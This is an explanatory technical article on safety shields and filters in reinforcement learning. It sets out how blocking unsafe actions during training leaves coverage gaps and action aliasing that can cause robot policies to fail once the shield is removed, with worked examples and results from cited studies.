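# Gaps in experience left by safety shields in reinforcement learning

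## How a shield sits between an agent and its environment

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a score, and adjusts itself to score better next time. A shield checks each action the agent proposes and blocks or replaces any it classifies as unsafe. Engineers use shields because trial and error with real robots, cars or power grids breaks things and can hurt people. But an agent whose shield blocked every dangerous mistake may not have learned to avoid them, and may make them once somebody removes the shield.

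Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, give a stark case. They trained three simulated robots to cross a ten-metre square arena with four round obstacles in it. During training a filter corrected any command that threatened a collision. When they switched the filter off, robots trained with soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, all reached their goals, and they collided in 98.3% of episodes. They had learned the errand without learning to avoid anything. (The team also flew small Crazyflie quadrotors with no filter, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone arrived without contact. Those drones ran policies from a different training method, built to repair this failure.)

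An agent trained behind a shield can also do worse at its task when the shield is removed. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) taught a simulated Crazyflie drone to trace a figure of eight behind a filter that enforced limits on position, speed and tilt. The drone scored 214 out of a possible 250 points with the filter and 31 without it. These scores come from the training setting with the best filtered score, and in some other settings removing the filter did not lower the score.

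### Learning by trial and error

At each moment the agent observes a state, for instance a drone's position and speed, and picks an action, such as a thrust for each rotor. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions (or to probabilities of actions), and learning means improving the policy.

The standard model of all this is the Markov decision process, a tuple $(S, A, P, r, \gamma)$: the states $S$, the actions $A$, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, the reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that achieves

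$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The sum is called the return. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now, so distant rewards still affect the agent's choices, but less than immediate ones.

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward. Many algorithms also learn a critic, a function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates how much future reward will follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, the algorithm moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, and it shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates. Algorithms such as soft actor-critic store past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer and keep learning from them long afterwards.

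A designer may write a penalty of 100 points for hitting a wall into the reward function, but the agent receives rewards only for the transitions it goes through, so the penalty cannot affect its learning until it first crashes. Before then, the critic extrapolates its estimate for flying at full speed towards the wall from nearby actions, and the estimate will be high if flying fast has usually earned high rewards. The agent then tries the action and crashes, which lowers the estimate. Trial and error normally corrects overestimates in this way, because a high estimate leads the agent to try the action.

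Agents also explore, meaning they try actions that do not look best to find out what those actions do. Without exploration, an agent would settle on the first tolerable behavior it found. As Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an ordinary agent explores largely at random and carries out undesired actions several times on its way to a good policy. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review by the researchers who introduced the technique, includes a small demonstration in which a delivery drone in a grid world had to dodge a second drone that was trying to hit it. The unshielded agent eventually learned to dodge, but its safety violations kept adding up. The shielded agent had no violations and learned to deliver in a fraction of the time.

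Confining an agent's crashes to a simulator, where they do no harm, fails when the simulator differs from the real machine or when learning has to continue in the real world. It also fails for catastrophes in the strict sense, meaning outcomes that the designers say must never happen, even during training.

### What a shield does to an action

Formally, a shield is a map $\phi$ from a state and a proposed action to an executed action:

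$$a_{\text{exec}} = \phi(s, a).$$

Suppose a drone hovers a metre from a wall and its policy selects a speed of 2 m/s towards it, when the fastest safe approach is 0.5 m/s. Krasowski and colleagues sort a shield's possible responses into masking, replacement and projection.

In masking, the shield removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses from the rest. If a policy gives three actions the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the mask removes the first, the other two scale up to 0.6 and 0.4. Masking suits a short list of discrete actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, gives the agent a yes/no mask over its actions at every training step. Strictly speaking, the map $\phi$ is then unnecessary, because the agent can propose only actions the shield permits.

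A replacement shield acts after the agent has chosen an action. If the agent proposes 2 m/s and the shield rejects it, the drone might instead hover or take a random safe action. The substitute need not resemble the proposal. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes a common version from control engineering, the simplex filter, which switches to a backup controller whenever the system is about to leave the set of safe states. The backup usually does the task less well, but it meets the safety constraints.

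Projection also acts after the choice but stays as close to the proposal as it can. The shield solves

$$\phi(s,a) = \arg\min_{\hat a}\; \lVert a - \hat a \rVert \quad \text{subject to } \hat a \text{ being safe in } s,$$

and the drone approaches the wall at 0.5 m/s. A shield of this kind, for continuous actions, is a safety filter, and both drone experiments above used one. Had the policy proposed 3 m/s or 5 m/s, the drone would still have moved at 0.5 m/s. Many proposals end in the same executed action, which is a loss of information that researchers call action aliasing.

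Terminology varies between fields. Researchers in formal verification call a shield "preemptive" if it acts before the agent chooses an action and "post-posed" if it acts afterward. Aerospace engineers use the term "run time assurance". Some authors reserve "shield" for devices computed on a finite model and call those for continuous systems "safety filters". All of these devices fit the definition above, as does a person ready to press a stop button.

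### The safe set and the least restrictive shield

A shield has to look more than one step ahead, because a disaster can become unavoidable before it happens. For example, a car heading for a cliff at 20 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s every second, needs 40 metres to stop. If it is still going 20 m/s when it is 30 metres from the edge, braking can't stop it in time.

The safe set contains the states from which some policy can avoid catastrophe forever. For a car that can only brake, these are the states in which the distance to the edge is more than $v^2/(2b)$, where $v$ is the speed and $b$ the braking rate. A perfect shield keeps the agent inside this set. At 41 metres the car is still inside it and stops a metre short of the edge if it brakes at once, but goes over if it brakes a tenth of a second late. This is a near-catastrophe state, in which catastrophe is close but correct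 action can still avoid it. Competence matters most in such states, but a shielded agent gets little practice in them because the shield either keeps it further back or does the braking.

There is a trivial way to keep a drone safe, which is never to let it take off. To rule this out, researchers ask that a shield be least restrictive. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, give an exact definition. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest safe set, and let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ contain the actions that are certain to keep the next state inside it. A shield is perfect if, for every state in $\Omega^*$,

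- $\phi(s,a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ for every action $a$ the agent might propose, and
- $\phi(s,a) = a$ whenever $a$ is already in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$.

A shield should block every unsafe action and leave every safe one unchanged. A shield that keeps a drone grounded meets the first condition but not the second, because it also blocks safe flights.

Real shields err on the side of caution and block some safe actions too. They need a model of the environment that covers everything that could go wrong, so the model also includes some failures that could not happen. In the scheme of Krasowski and colleagues, the safety check may reject a safe action but must never pass an unsafe one. This is appropriate for preventing accidents, but each needless rejection removes a harmless experience the agent could have learned from.

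### From runtime monitors to shielded learning

Long before shields were used in machine learning, computer scientists attached monitors to running programs they could not fully verify. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) traces the idea from Schneider's monitors, which halt a program when it breaks a rule, to the "edit automata" of Ligatti and colleagues, which suppress or insert actions. Neither suits a hardware controller, which must output something at every tick without delay. Bloem and colleagues therefore built a component that corrects a wrong output at once and changes as little as possible. Their example was a traffic light at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller might be far too complicated to verify, but a small shield can still guarantee that the two roads never have a green light at the same time. They called the requirement to leave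 correct outputs alone "minimum interference", which means the same as "least restrictive".

Two years later, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) replaced the traffic controller with a learning agent. They defined safe reinforcement learning as learning an optimal policy while satisfying a safety specification "during the learning and execution phases". They considered two ways to reward the agent when the shield overrules it. One is to punish the rejected action, which gives the agent a reason to avoid it but doesn't guarantee that the finished policy is free of unsafe actions. The other is to credit the rejected action with the reward that the safe substitute earned. Unsafe actions can then become part of an optimal policy, because the shield replaces them with safe ones. Alshiekh and colleagues concluded that in either case the shield has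 to stay on after learning ends.

### Where the shield is on, and why anyone removes it

A team can leave the shield out of training and add it at deployment. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) does this with driving policies that were unsafe on their own. The best filter eliminated collisions and raised traffic flow from 0.87 to about 1.2 vehicles per second because more cars reached their exits. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also adds its shield at deployment, partly because a policy trained in a simulator may misbehave on a real robot. The weakness is that the policy has no experience of acting with the shield. In the figure-of-eight experiment, drones trained without a filter or any penalty for breaking the limits averaged 222 points without the filter and 200 with it.

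The shield can also be on in both phases, as Alshiekh and colleagues intended and as Oh and colleagues recommend. The policy then only has to perform well with the shield it trained with. It may fail without the shield, but that doesn't matter as long as the shield keeps working.

In the remaining arrangement, shield-free deployment, the agent trains with a shield and the policy then runs without one. Gaps in experience become dangerous here because the policy has not learned from crashes, as one trained freely in a simulator has, and no longer has a shield to catch its errors. It may reach states that appear rarely or never in its training data, which is the coverage gap.

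The reason engineers most readily give for removing the shield is computing time. In a team of robots, the shield has to check every pair, so 3 robots give it 3 pairs and 20 robots give it 190. Gadipudi and colleagues measured 0.3 milliseconds per decision for their shield with three robots and 16.9 with twenty, while the learned policy took a constant 0.6 milliseconds per robot. The robots decide every 50 milliseconds, so even with twenty robots, computing time alone is not enough to require removing the shield.

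Missing information is the harder obstacle. The same filter needs the position and proposed action of every robot in the team, collected in one place twenty times a second. Robots that see only a few metres and have no radio link cannot supply that. A single robot may also lack the information its shield needs. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) trained a humanoid robot behind a filter in simulation and then let it climb real stairs without one, citing the robot's tight limits on real-time computing and its noisy estimates of its own state.

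Sometimes nobody has a model of the new environment. Krasowski and colleagues state that methods with hard guarantees do not apply where no adequate safety model exists. A learned policy will still run in an unfamiliar building because it needs only its observations, but a shield built on a map of the training hall would check the robot's path against the walls of that hall instead of those of the building.

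## What blocking removes from the agent's experience

Blocking deprives an agent of experience in two ways. The first is the coverage gap, which is the lack of data on states that the shield keeps the agent out of. The second is action aliasing, which occurs in states the agent does visit. When the shield replaces an unsafe action there, the data contain the harmless outcome of the substitute instead of what the unsafe action would have done.

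A drone whose shield stops it half a metre from every wall has both a coverage gap and aliasing. It has never been 20 centimetres from a wall, and at half a metre it may have proposed flying into the wall a thousand times and hovered each time. More training behind the same shield doesn't help, because the drone gets no closer and still hovers whenever it proposes flying into the wall. Showing the policy new states can fill the coverage gap, but fixing aliasing requires changing what the agent learns from states it already visits. Gadipudi and colleagues tested a repair for each problem separately on their robots, and each one sharply reduced collisions.

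### Where skill can still prevent a catastrophe

Some of the missing states matter much more than others. In the earlier example, a car heading for a cliff at 20 m/s needs 40 metres to stop. Suppose its shield leaves a 10-metre margin and starts braking 50 metres from the edge.

The training data contain many moments when the car is at the shield's boundary, 50 metres from the edge, but the shield did the braking in all of them. The data contain nothing from between 50 and 40 metres, where a driver who brakes fully can still stop in time. Below 40 metres, at that speed, the car goes over the edge however the driver brakes. So the driver's competence decides the outcome at the boundary and in the ten metres past it, and data from closer to the edge would be worth little.

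Oh and colleagues define the failure set as the states where a safety margin $g(s)$, such as the distance to the edge, is below zero. The largest safe set $\Omega^*$ contains only states from which some policy is certain to avoid failure. It therefore excludes both the states where a crash is inevitable and any state from which even the best policy fails once in a million attempts. Skill can still matter a great deal in the second kind of state, since a poor policy might fail every time.

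If shields were perfect, the training data would lack only the states outside $\Omega^*$, which no policy is certain to survive. Recoverable states go missing because real shields add a margin. The filter of Gadipudi and colleagues, for example, works with the quantity

$$h = (\text{distance between centres}) - (\text{the two radii}) - \rho,$$

where $\rho$ is a safety margin. It keeps $h$ above zero, but a robot touches an obstacle only when $h$ falls below $-\rho$. The band between 0 and $-\rho$ is recoverable, and for robots that can set their velocity directly it never occurs in training. (Even a perfect shield only permits visits to the edge of $\Omega^*$. An agent that does its task well may have little reason to go there.)

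*Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) defines a state as critical if the expected return varies a lot from one action to another. The test environment was a grid of 121 positions with a reward of +1 at the goal and −1 at the cliffs. The obvious critical state was the one between two cliffs, where the choice of action determines success or failure. Measuring this variance requires reasonable estimates of the return for each action, which is a problem for a shielded agent.

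### A worked example with six cells

Six cells lie in a row, numbered 0 to 5. Cell 0 is a drop, with a reward of −100, and cell 5 is the goal, with a reward of +10. Entering either one ends the episode. All other moves earn nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent starts in cell 2 and can move left or right. During training, a shield replaces any move into cell 1 with "stay".

The agent keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, all of which start at 0, and files each experience under the action it proposed. With enough exploration its estimates settle as follows. Moving right from cell 4 earns 10, moving right from cell 3 is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, and therefore

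$$V(2) = Q(2,\text{right}) = 0.9 \times 9 = 8.1.$$

Moving left from cell 2 earns nothing and leaves the agent where it was, so

$$Q(2,\text{left}) = 0 + 0.9 \times V(2) = 7.29.$$

The agent never enters cell 1, and both of its values there stay at 0. An agent that had trained without a shield, and had fallen often enough to learn from it, would have different estimates in cells 1 and 2:

| Cell | Left, shielded | Right, shielded | Left, unshielded | Right, unshielded |
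|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (never updated) | 0 (never updated) | −100 | 7.29 |
| 2 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 6.56 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 7.29 | 9 | 7.29 | 9 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 10 | 8.1 | 10 |

When the shielded agent tries to step towards the drop, it loses 0.81 points because it arrives one step later. To the agent, the blocked move looks like a harmless pause, with the same value as a safe step back from cell 3 to cell 2.

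Now remove the shield and freeze the policy. At first nothing goes wrong. The agent walks from 2 to 5 every time, and a thousand test runs would find no fault. Then the floor gets wet, and each time the agent sets off to the right from cell 2 it has a 5% chance of slipping into cell 1. There it finds two estimates of 0 and breaks the tie at random. Half the time it steps left and falls. Otherwise it returns to cell 2, where it runs the same risk again. If $p$ is the probability of a fall from cell 2, then

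$$p = 0.05 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{0.025}{0.975} \approx 0.026.$$

The agent falls in about 2.6% of episodes, or one in 39. An agent that had learned what to do in cell 1 would respond to every slip by stepping right and would never fall. Slipping lowers its expected return only from 8.1 to 8.02, while the shielded agent's return drops to 5.56.

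The variance measure fails in this example too. In cell 1, the unshielded agent's estimates, −100 and 7.29, have a variance of about 2,900, by far the highest in the row. The shielded agent's estimates there have zero variance, so the measure would rank the most critical cell as the least critical.

The coverage gap caused the falls so far, because the agent never chose to enter cell 1. Aliasing distorted the estimate for moving left from cell 2, which is 7.29 in the agent's table. For this policy on the wet floor, the move's true value is about −43, since the agent would then be in cell 1 without knowing what to do. Only a difference of 0.81 between two estimates keeps the agent from choosing to step left, and a neural network's approximation error can easily exceed that.

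A less restrictive shield removes different experience. Cell 1 belongs to the safe set, since an agent there can always step right, so a perfect shield would let the agent enter it and block only the step from cell 1 into the drop. The agent would then learn that moving right from cell 1 is worth 7.29 and would walk back after a slip, which closes the coverage gap. But moving left from cell 1 would appear to be worth $0.9 \times 7.29 = 6.56$, only 0.73 less than moving right, when the true difference is more than 107.

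How the agent records blocked actions also matters. It could record each experience under the action that the shield executed. Langlois and Everitt (2021) prove in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that Q-learning, the table method used here, then converges to the correct values for the unshielded environment if the agent keeps executing every action in every state. A shield violates this condition because it blocks unsafe actions, including those the agent picks at random while exploring.

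In the six cells, the estimate for moving left from cell 2 would then never change from its starting value. Starting at 0 happens to be harmless, but if every estimate started at 20, the agent would propose "left" in cell 2 forever. The shield would block it each time, and the agent would stay in place without ever learning why. Without the shield, it would move into cell 1, choose its next move at random, and, if that brought it back to cell 2, try again until it fell. Starting values of 20 are artificial, but a neural network's estimate for an action it has never executed is no better grounded.

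Unlike a table, a network has no blank entries and extrapolates from neighbouring states, which can help. Here it would probably get cell 1 right, because moving right is best everywhere else. In the car example, however, driving on is best at every distance where the shield does not intervene, so the same kind of extrapolation would take the car over the cliff.

### How a filter makes many actions look the same

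The cells have only one blocked move, but with continuous actions a shield blocks infinitely many. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) shows which of them become indistinguishable when a safety filter uses projection.

Suppose a drone chooses two velocity components, $a = (a_1, a_2)$, and that at this moment neither may exceed 1 m/s. The filter turns the proposals (1.5, 0.2), (3, 0.2) and (50, 0.2) all into (1, 0.2). They lie on a line that leaves the boundary of the safe actions at a right angle, called the normal. At a corner, where two limits meet, the normals fan out into a wedge, and the filter sends every proposal with both components above 1 to the single action (1, 1). In general, if the safe actions form a convex set and $a_b$ is an action on its boundary, the normal cone at $a_b$ is

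$$N(a_b) = \{\, n : n^{\top}(a - a_b) \le 0 \ \text{ for every safe action } a \,\}.$$

The filter maps every unsafe action of the form $a_b + \zeta n$, with $\zeta > 0$ and $n$ in $N(a_b)$, to $a_b$. All these proposals lead to the same next state and earn the same reward, so their values are equal:

$$Q(s,\, a_b + \zeta n) = Q(s,\, a_b).$$

Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic. What it does to learning depends on where the designers place the filter in their calculations.

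They can treat it as part of the environment. The learning algorithm then stays as it was, the critic estimates the value of the agent's proposals, and the effect of the filter reaches the critic only through the data. For a deterministic policy $\pi_\theta$, one that picks a single action in each state, the algorithm adjusts the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\; \nabla_a Q(s,a).$$

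If the critic is accurate, $Q$ is flat along the normal, so its gradient has no component in that direction. A policy that proposes 3 m/s gets no signal to come down to 1 m/s or to keep from drifting up to 50 m/s. An inaccurate critic can help, because it is seldom perfectly flat and its slope may lead back towards safe actions. Markgraf and colleagues trained a critic for one fixed state of a simulated quadrotor and let a policy take 50 gradient steps. Without a filter, the policy reached the best action, which was safe. With the filter in the environment, the policy never entered the set of safe actions, and even projecting its final proposal onto that set did not give the best safe action.

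The alternative is to treat the filter as the last layer of the policy. The executed action then counts as the policy's own output, and the critic only ever evaluates safe actions, so it has no flat region. But the gradient now has to pass through the filter $\phi$:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \phi(s, \pi_\theta(s)) = \nabla_a \phi(s,a)\; \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s).$$

The matrix $\nabla_a \phi$, the filter's Jacobian, describes how the executed action changes when the proposal changes a little. For the proposal (3, 0.2) the first component of the executed action is stuck at 1, while the second still follows the proposal, so

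$$\nabla_a \phi = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has rank one instead of two, and it multiplies any correction to the first component by zero. For the proposal (3, 3), the whole matrix is zero, so the agent learns nothing from that state. A more accurate critic would not help, because the gradient vanishes in the filter.

Some designs mix the two arrangements. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores both the proposed and the executed action in the replay buffer but trains the critic on the executed one, so the critic doesn't learn from misleading pairs of an unsafe proposal and a safe outcome. But the critic then has no data on unsafe proposals, and any estimate it gives for them is an extrapolation. The design therefore adds a penalty that steers the policy towards proposing actions the filter doesn't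 need to change.

### What happened in four control tasks

Markgraf and colleagues prove that both placements of the filter have the same optimal value function, so in theory the choice between them should not matter. They also prove that every update is identical for one family of algorithms, those with randomised policies and a critic that values only states. With deterministic policies, however, the placement affects whether training reaches the optimum.

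They tested this on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, holding a quadrotor steady, steering a point robot around three obstacles, and running the battery and heat pump of a building. They used TD3 to represent algorithms with deterministic policies and A2C to represent those with randomised policies. Each result comes from seven training runs, evaluated on ten random seeds. The table gives the mean return, where closer to zero is better, with the mean number of filter interventions in brackets.

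| Task | TD3, filter in environment | TD3, filter in policy | A2C, either arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 (0.01) | −10.5 (4.1) | −177.1 (170.0) |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 (194.2) | −66.3 (199.7) | −66.1 (199.9) |
| Navigation | −34.2 (83.9) | −51.3 (81.7) | −19.5 (56.9) |
| Building energy | −16.1 (17.2) | −26.5 (23.0) | −14.1 (17.5) |

With TD3, placing the filter inside the policy gave worse returns on three of the four tasks, and several of those runs failed to converge. It also took 3.6 to 12 times as long to compute. The results varied widely, with standard deviations of 20 and 23 points in navigation, so the size of each difference is less certain than the overall pattern. This pattern fits the theory that a deficient Jacobian always impairs learning, whereas a flat critic does so only to the extent that the critic is accurate.

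The filter stayed on in all these tests, so the returns don't show how the policies would behave without it, but the intervention counts give a hint. On the quadrotor they cluster just below 200, with almost no variation for A2C, which suggests that episodes lasted about 200 steps and the filter corrected the action at nearly every step. Such a policy's own proposals have hardly ever been carried out. On the pendulum, however, TD3 with the filter in the environment needed almost no corrections. Agreement between task and safety can't explain the contrast, because both are balancing tasks whose target lies well inside the safe set. A2C also needed 170 corrections on the same pendulum. Aliasing removes the incentive to propose safe actions, but an agent may still learn to propose them because they serve the task. When Markgraf and colleagues restored some of that incentive by penalizing corrected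 proposals, TD3's interventions on the quadrotor fell from 194 to as few as 46.

While the filter stays in place, unsafe proposals do no physical harm, although they can still hurt performance. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) makes use of this by training each policy to cooperate with its filter and then deploying the two together. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) notes that training still suffers if the filter intervenes often, because the algorithm computes its policy gradients from actions that the agent did not execute.

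### From a small error to an unfamiliar state

Removing the filter has no effect until the policy proposes an unsafe action. Gadipudi and colleagues prove that their robots' unfiltered path departs from the filtered one only where the policy violates a constraint that the filter would have enforced. A shielded agent is likely to commit such violations at the boundary, where aliasing left its unsafe proposals uncorrected. The violations carry it into states for which it has no trained response because of the coverage gap.

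To say how bad the gap is, they borrow a condition from offline reinforcement learning, which trains agents on fixed sets of recorded data. Let $D$ be the distribution of states in the policy's training data, and $d_t$ the distribution of states that the deployed policy reaches at step $t$. The data cover the deployment if some constant $C \ge 1$ satisfies

$$d_t(E) \le C \cdot D(E)$$

for every set of states $E$ and every step $t$ up to the end of the task. If 1% of the training states lie close to a wall and the deployed robot spends 5% of its time there, $C$ has to be at least 5. The constant limits how much worse the policy's errors can be in deployment than in training, because the average of any squared error over the deployed states is at most $C$ times its average over the training states.

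For robots that can set their velocity directly and start inside the safe set, Gadipudi and colleagues turn this into a bound on collisions:

$$\Pr(\text{collision at step } t) \;\le\; \frac{C \;\mathbb{E}_{D}[\nu^2]}{(\alpha\rho)^2}.$$

Here $\nu$ is the amount by which the policy violates the filter's constraint, $\rho$ is the safety margin from before, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the filter lets a robot approach an obstacle. The bound applies to one constraint, such as one obstacle. If the root mean square of $\nu$ on the training states is 1% of $\alpha\rho$, the bound is $C/10{,}000$. The robot then has at most a 0.05% chance of hitting that obstacle at any given step if $C = 5$, but the bound is an uninformative 100% if $C = 10{,}000$.

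Behind a shield, $C$ is often infinite. In the six-cell example, the training data never include cell 1, so $D(\{1\}) = 0$, but the deployed agent has a 5% probability of being there after one step on the wet floor. No finite multiple of zero reaches 5%, so $C$ is infinite. This means that good results on the training states put no limit on the probability of a fall, although the agent will not necessarily fall. The agent in the example makes no mistakes in the cells it trained on, but it falls in 0% to 5% of episodes, depending on how it breaks the tie in cell 1.

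Coverage can also shrink during training. As a policy improves, it visits the edge of the safe set less often, so its newest data contain fewer examples from there. *FAITH* (2026), which learns its safety filter and the task together, keeps older unsafe and near-boundary transitions in the replay buffer, partly to stop the filter from forgetting them.

A policy that crosses the boundary may stop a short way into the margin. The filter's constraint limits a robot's speed towards an obstacle to $\alpha h$. Once $h$ is negative, the constraint requires the robot to back away, and to do so faster the deeper it is in the margin. If $\alpha = 2$ per second and a policy always exceeds the permitted approach speed by 0.1 m/s, the robot stands still five centimetres into the margin, where the constraint requires it to retreat at 0.1 m/s. Gadipudi and colleagues prove more generally that if the violation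 never exceeds $\bar\nu$, a robot that starts in the safe set never gets deeper into the margin than $\bar\nu/\alpha$. This is reassuring only if the policy's violations also stay small inside the margin, and data collected with the filter on contain no examples from there.

### Compounding error in imitation learning

Imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings, has a longer history with the same difficulty. A good driver stays in the lane, so the recordings hardly show what to do when the car is halfway off the road. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. If the copy errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert visits, and each step costs at most 1, its total cost over $T$ steps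 satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's cost. One factor of $T$ is there because the copy has $T$ chances to make its first mistake. The other is there because that mistake may take it to states it has never seen, where it can go on making mistakes until the end. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, independent mistakes would add up to 0.1 on average, but the bound allows 10. In some problems the cost really does grow with the square of $T$.

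How much the copy loses depends largely on whether its mistakes can be corrected. Ross and colleagues show that the extra loss is only $uT\epsilon$ if the copy's error rate is $\epsilon$ in the states it reaches itself and no single wrong action loses more than $u$ when the expert takes over afterwards. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, call the largest loss from a single wrong action, measured this way, the recoverability parameter. In the six-cell task, a wrong move loses about 1.5 points in cell 2 and 107 points in cell 1, so cell 1, the one cell that the shield removed from the data, determines the parameter for the whole task.

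Foster and colleagues also show that the quadratic bound is too pessimistic for many problems. They trained copies with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a copy heavily for giving a low probability to the expert's action. If the expert is deterministic and the same policy applies at every step, the gap between the copy's performance and the expert's then grows only in proportion to the number of steps, and it does not grow at all if the total reward is held fixed. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copies did no worse in longer episodes. The result assumes that the class of policies considered contains the expert, so that with enough data the copy can match the expert and stay on its path. A shielded agent lacks this protection because the safe behavior in its data came from the policy and the shield together, and ordinary reinforcement learning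 does not train the policy to reproduce what the shield did.

The problem is worse when actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a copy's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that settle by themselves after a disturbance. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, that the learner cannot distinguish using the recordings. Both systems are stable if the learner does nothing, but any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the expert well destabilises one of them. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control led to larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy tested.

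The proof covers programs that learn only from an expert's recordings, so it does not carry over directly to an agent that explores. Exploration helps a shielded agent because it has been all over the permitted region. If a gust pushes a drone off course in the middle of the arena, the drone is somewhere it has been before. Simchowitz and colleagues find that varied data also help imitators. If the expert's recordings spread widely enough around the usual path, simple copying works with little compounding of errors. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds on this by collecting exploratory data on purpose. But a shield keeps the agent from collecting data beyond its boundary, so an agent that a gust pushes over the boundary has no more experience to draw on than the imitator has off the road.

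## Shields computed from a formal model

The shield in the six-cell example blocked one move and was simple enough to write by hand. A drone in traffic has far too many dangerous moves to list that way, so researchers in formal verification compute the list. They write down a safety rule and a model of the environment, and a program works out which actions in each state still allow the rule to be kept. The resulting shield identifies every action that is unsafe according to its model. Designers decide separately whether to give the agent any of this information, and their choice matters once the shield is removed.

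### From a safety rule to a list of allowed actions

Alshiekh and colleagues work through the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in when the inlet valve is open. The agent operates the valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

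The designer states these demands in linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about sequences of events. In this notation, $G$ means "at every step from now on" and $X$ means "at the next step". With one step per second, the rule for the tank is

$$G(\text{level} > 0)\;\wedge\; G(\text{level} < 100)\;\wedge\; G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big),$$

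plus a mirror-image clause for opening the valve.

The designer also supplies an abstract model of the environment. The model leaves out everything irrelevant to the rule, such as the heater's energy use, which the agent has to learn. It must include every change in the water level that could happen, but it doesn't need their probabilities.

A program then combines the rule and the model into a game between the agent, which sets the valve, and the environment, which determines how much water flows. The agent loses if the rule is ever violated. For the tank, this game has 602 states. The program starts from the states that violate the rule and works backwards. It marks a state as dangerous if, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond in a way that leads to a violation or to a state already marked. Suppose the tank holds 97 litres and the valve has to stay open for two more seconds.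 This state doesn't violate the rule, but the program marks it because another 4 litres may arrive and closing the valve early would break the rule about wear. The program repeats this process until it finds no new states to mark. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, this takes time proportional to the size of the model. The unmarked states are the model's safe set, known in this literature as the winning region.

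In each state, the shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to keep the game in the winning region. It forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. It also forbids closing the valve when the tank holds less than 4 litres, since three seconds of outflow could remove 3. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation.

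### Blocking by risk instead of certainty

Worst-case reasoning can rule out too much. In one of the review's examples, wind may push a delivery drone eastward at any step. In a cell beside a building, any move could then hit the wall, so the program marks the cell as dangerous. It then marks cells two and three steps away, even if gusts are rare and three in a row are rarer.

A probabilistic shield takes the likelihood of such events into account. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* defines the risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$, within a horizon of $k$ steps, as

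$$\text{risk}_k(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p^{\min}_{k-1}(s').$$

Here $p^{\min}_{k-1}(s')$ is the lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching an unsafe state from $s'$ within the remaining $k-1$ steps. It equals 1 if $s'$ is unsafe. The shield blocks the action if its risk exceeds a threshold $\delta$. If every action exceeds the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky ones. Designers usually choose a finite horizon because even a tiny risk per step grows to near certainty over unlimited time, so hardly any action would pass.

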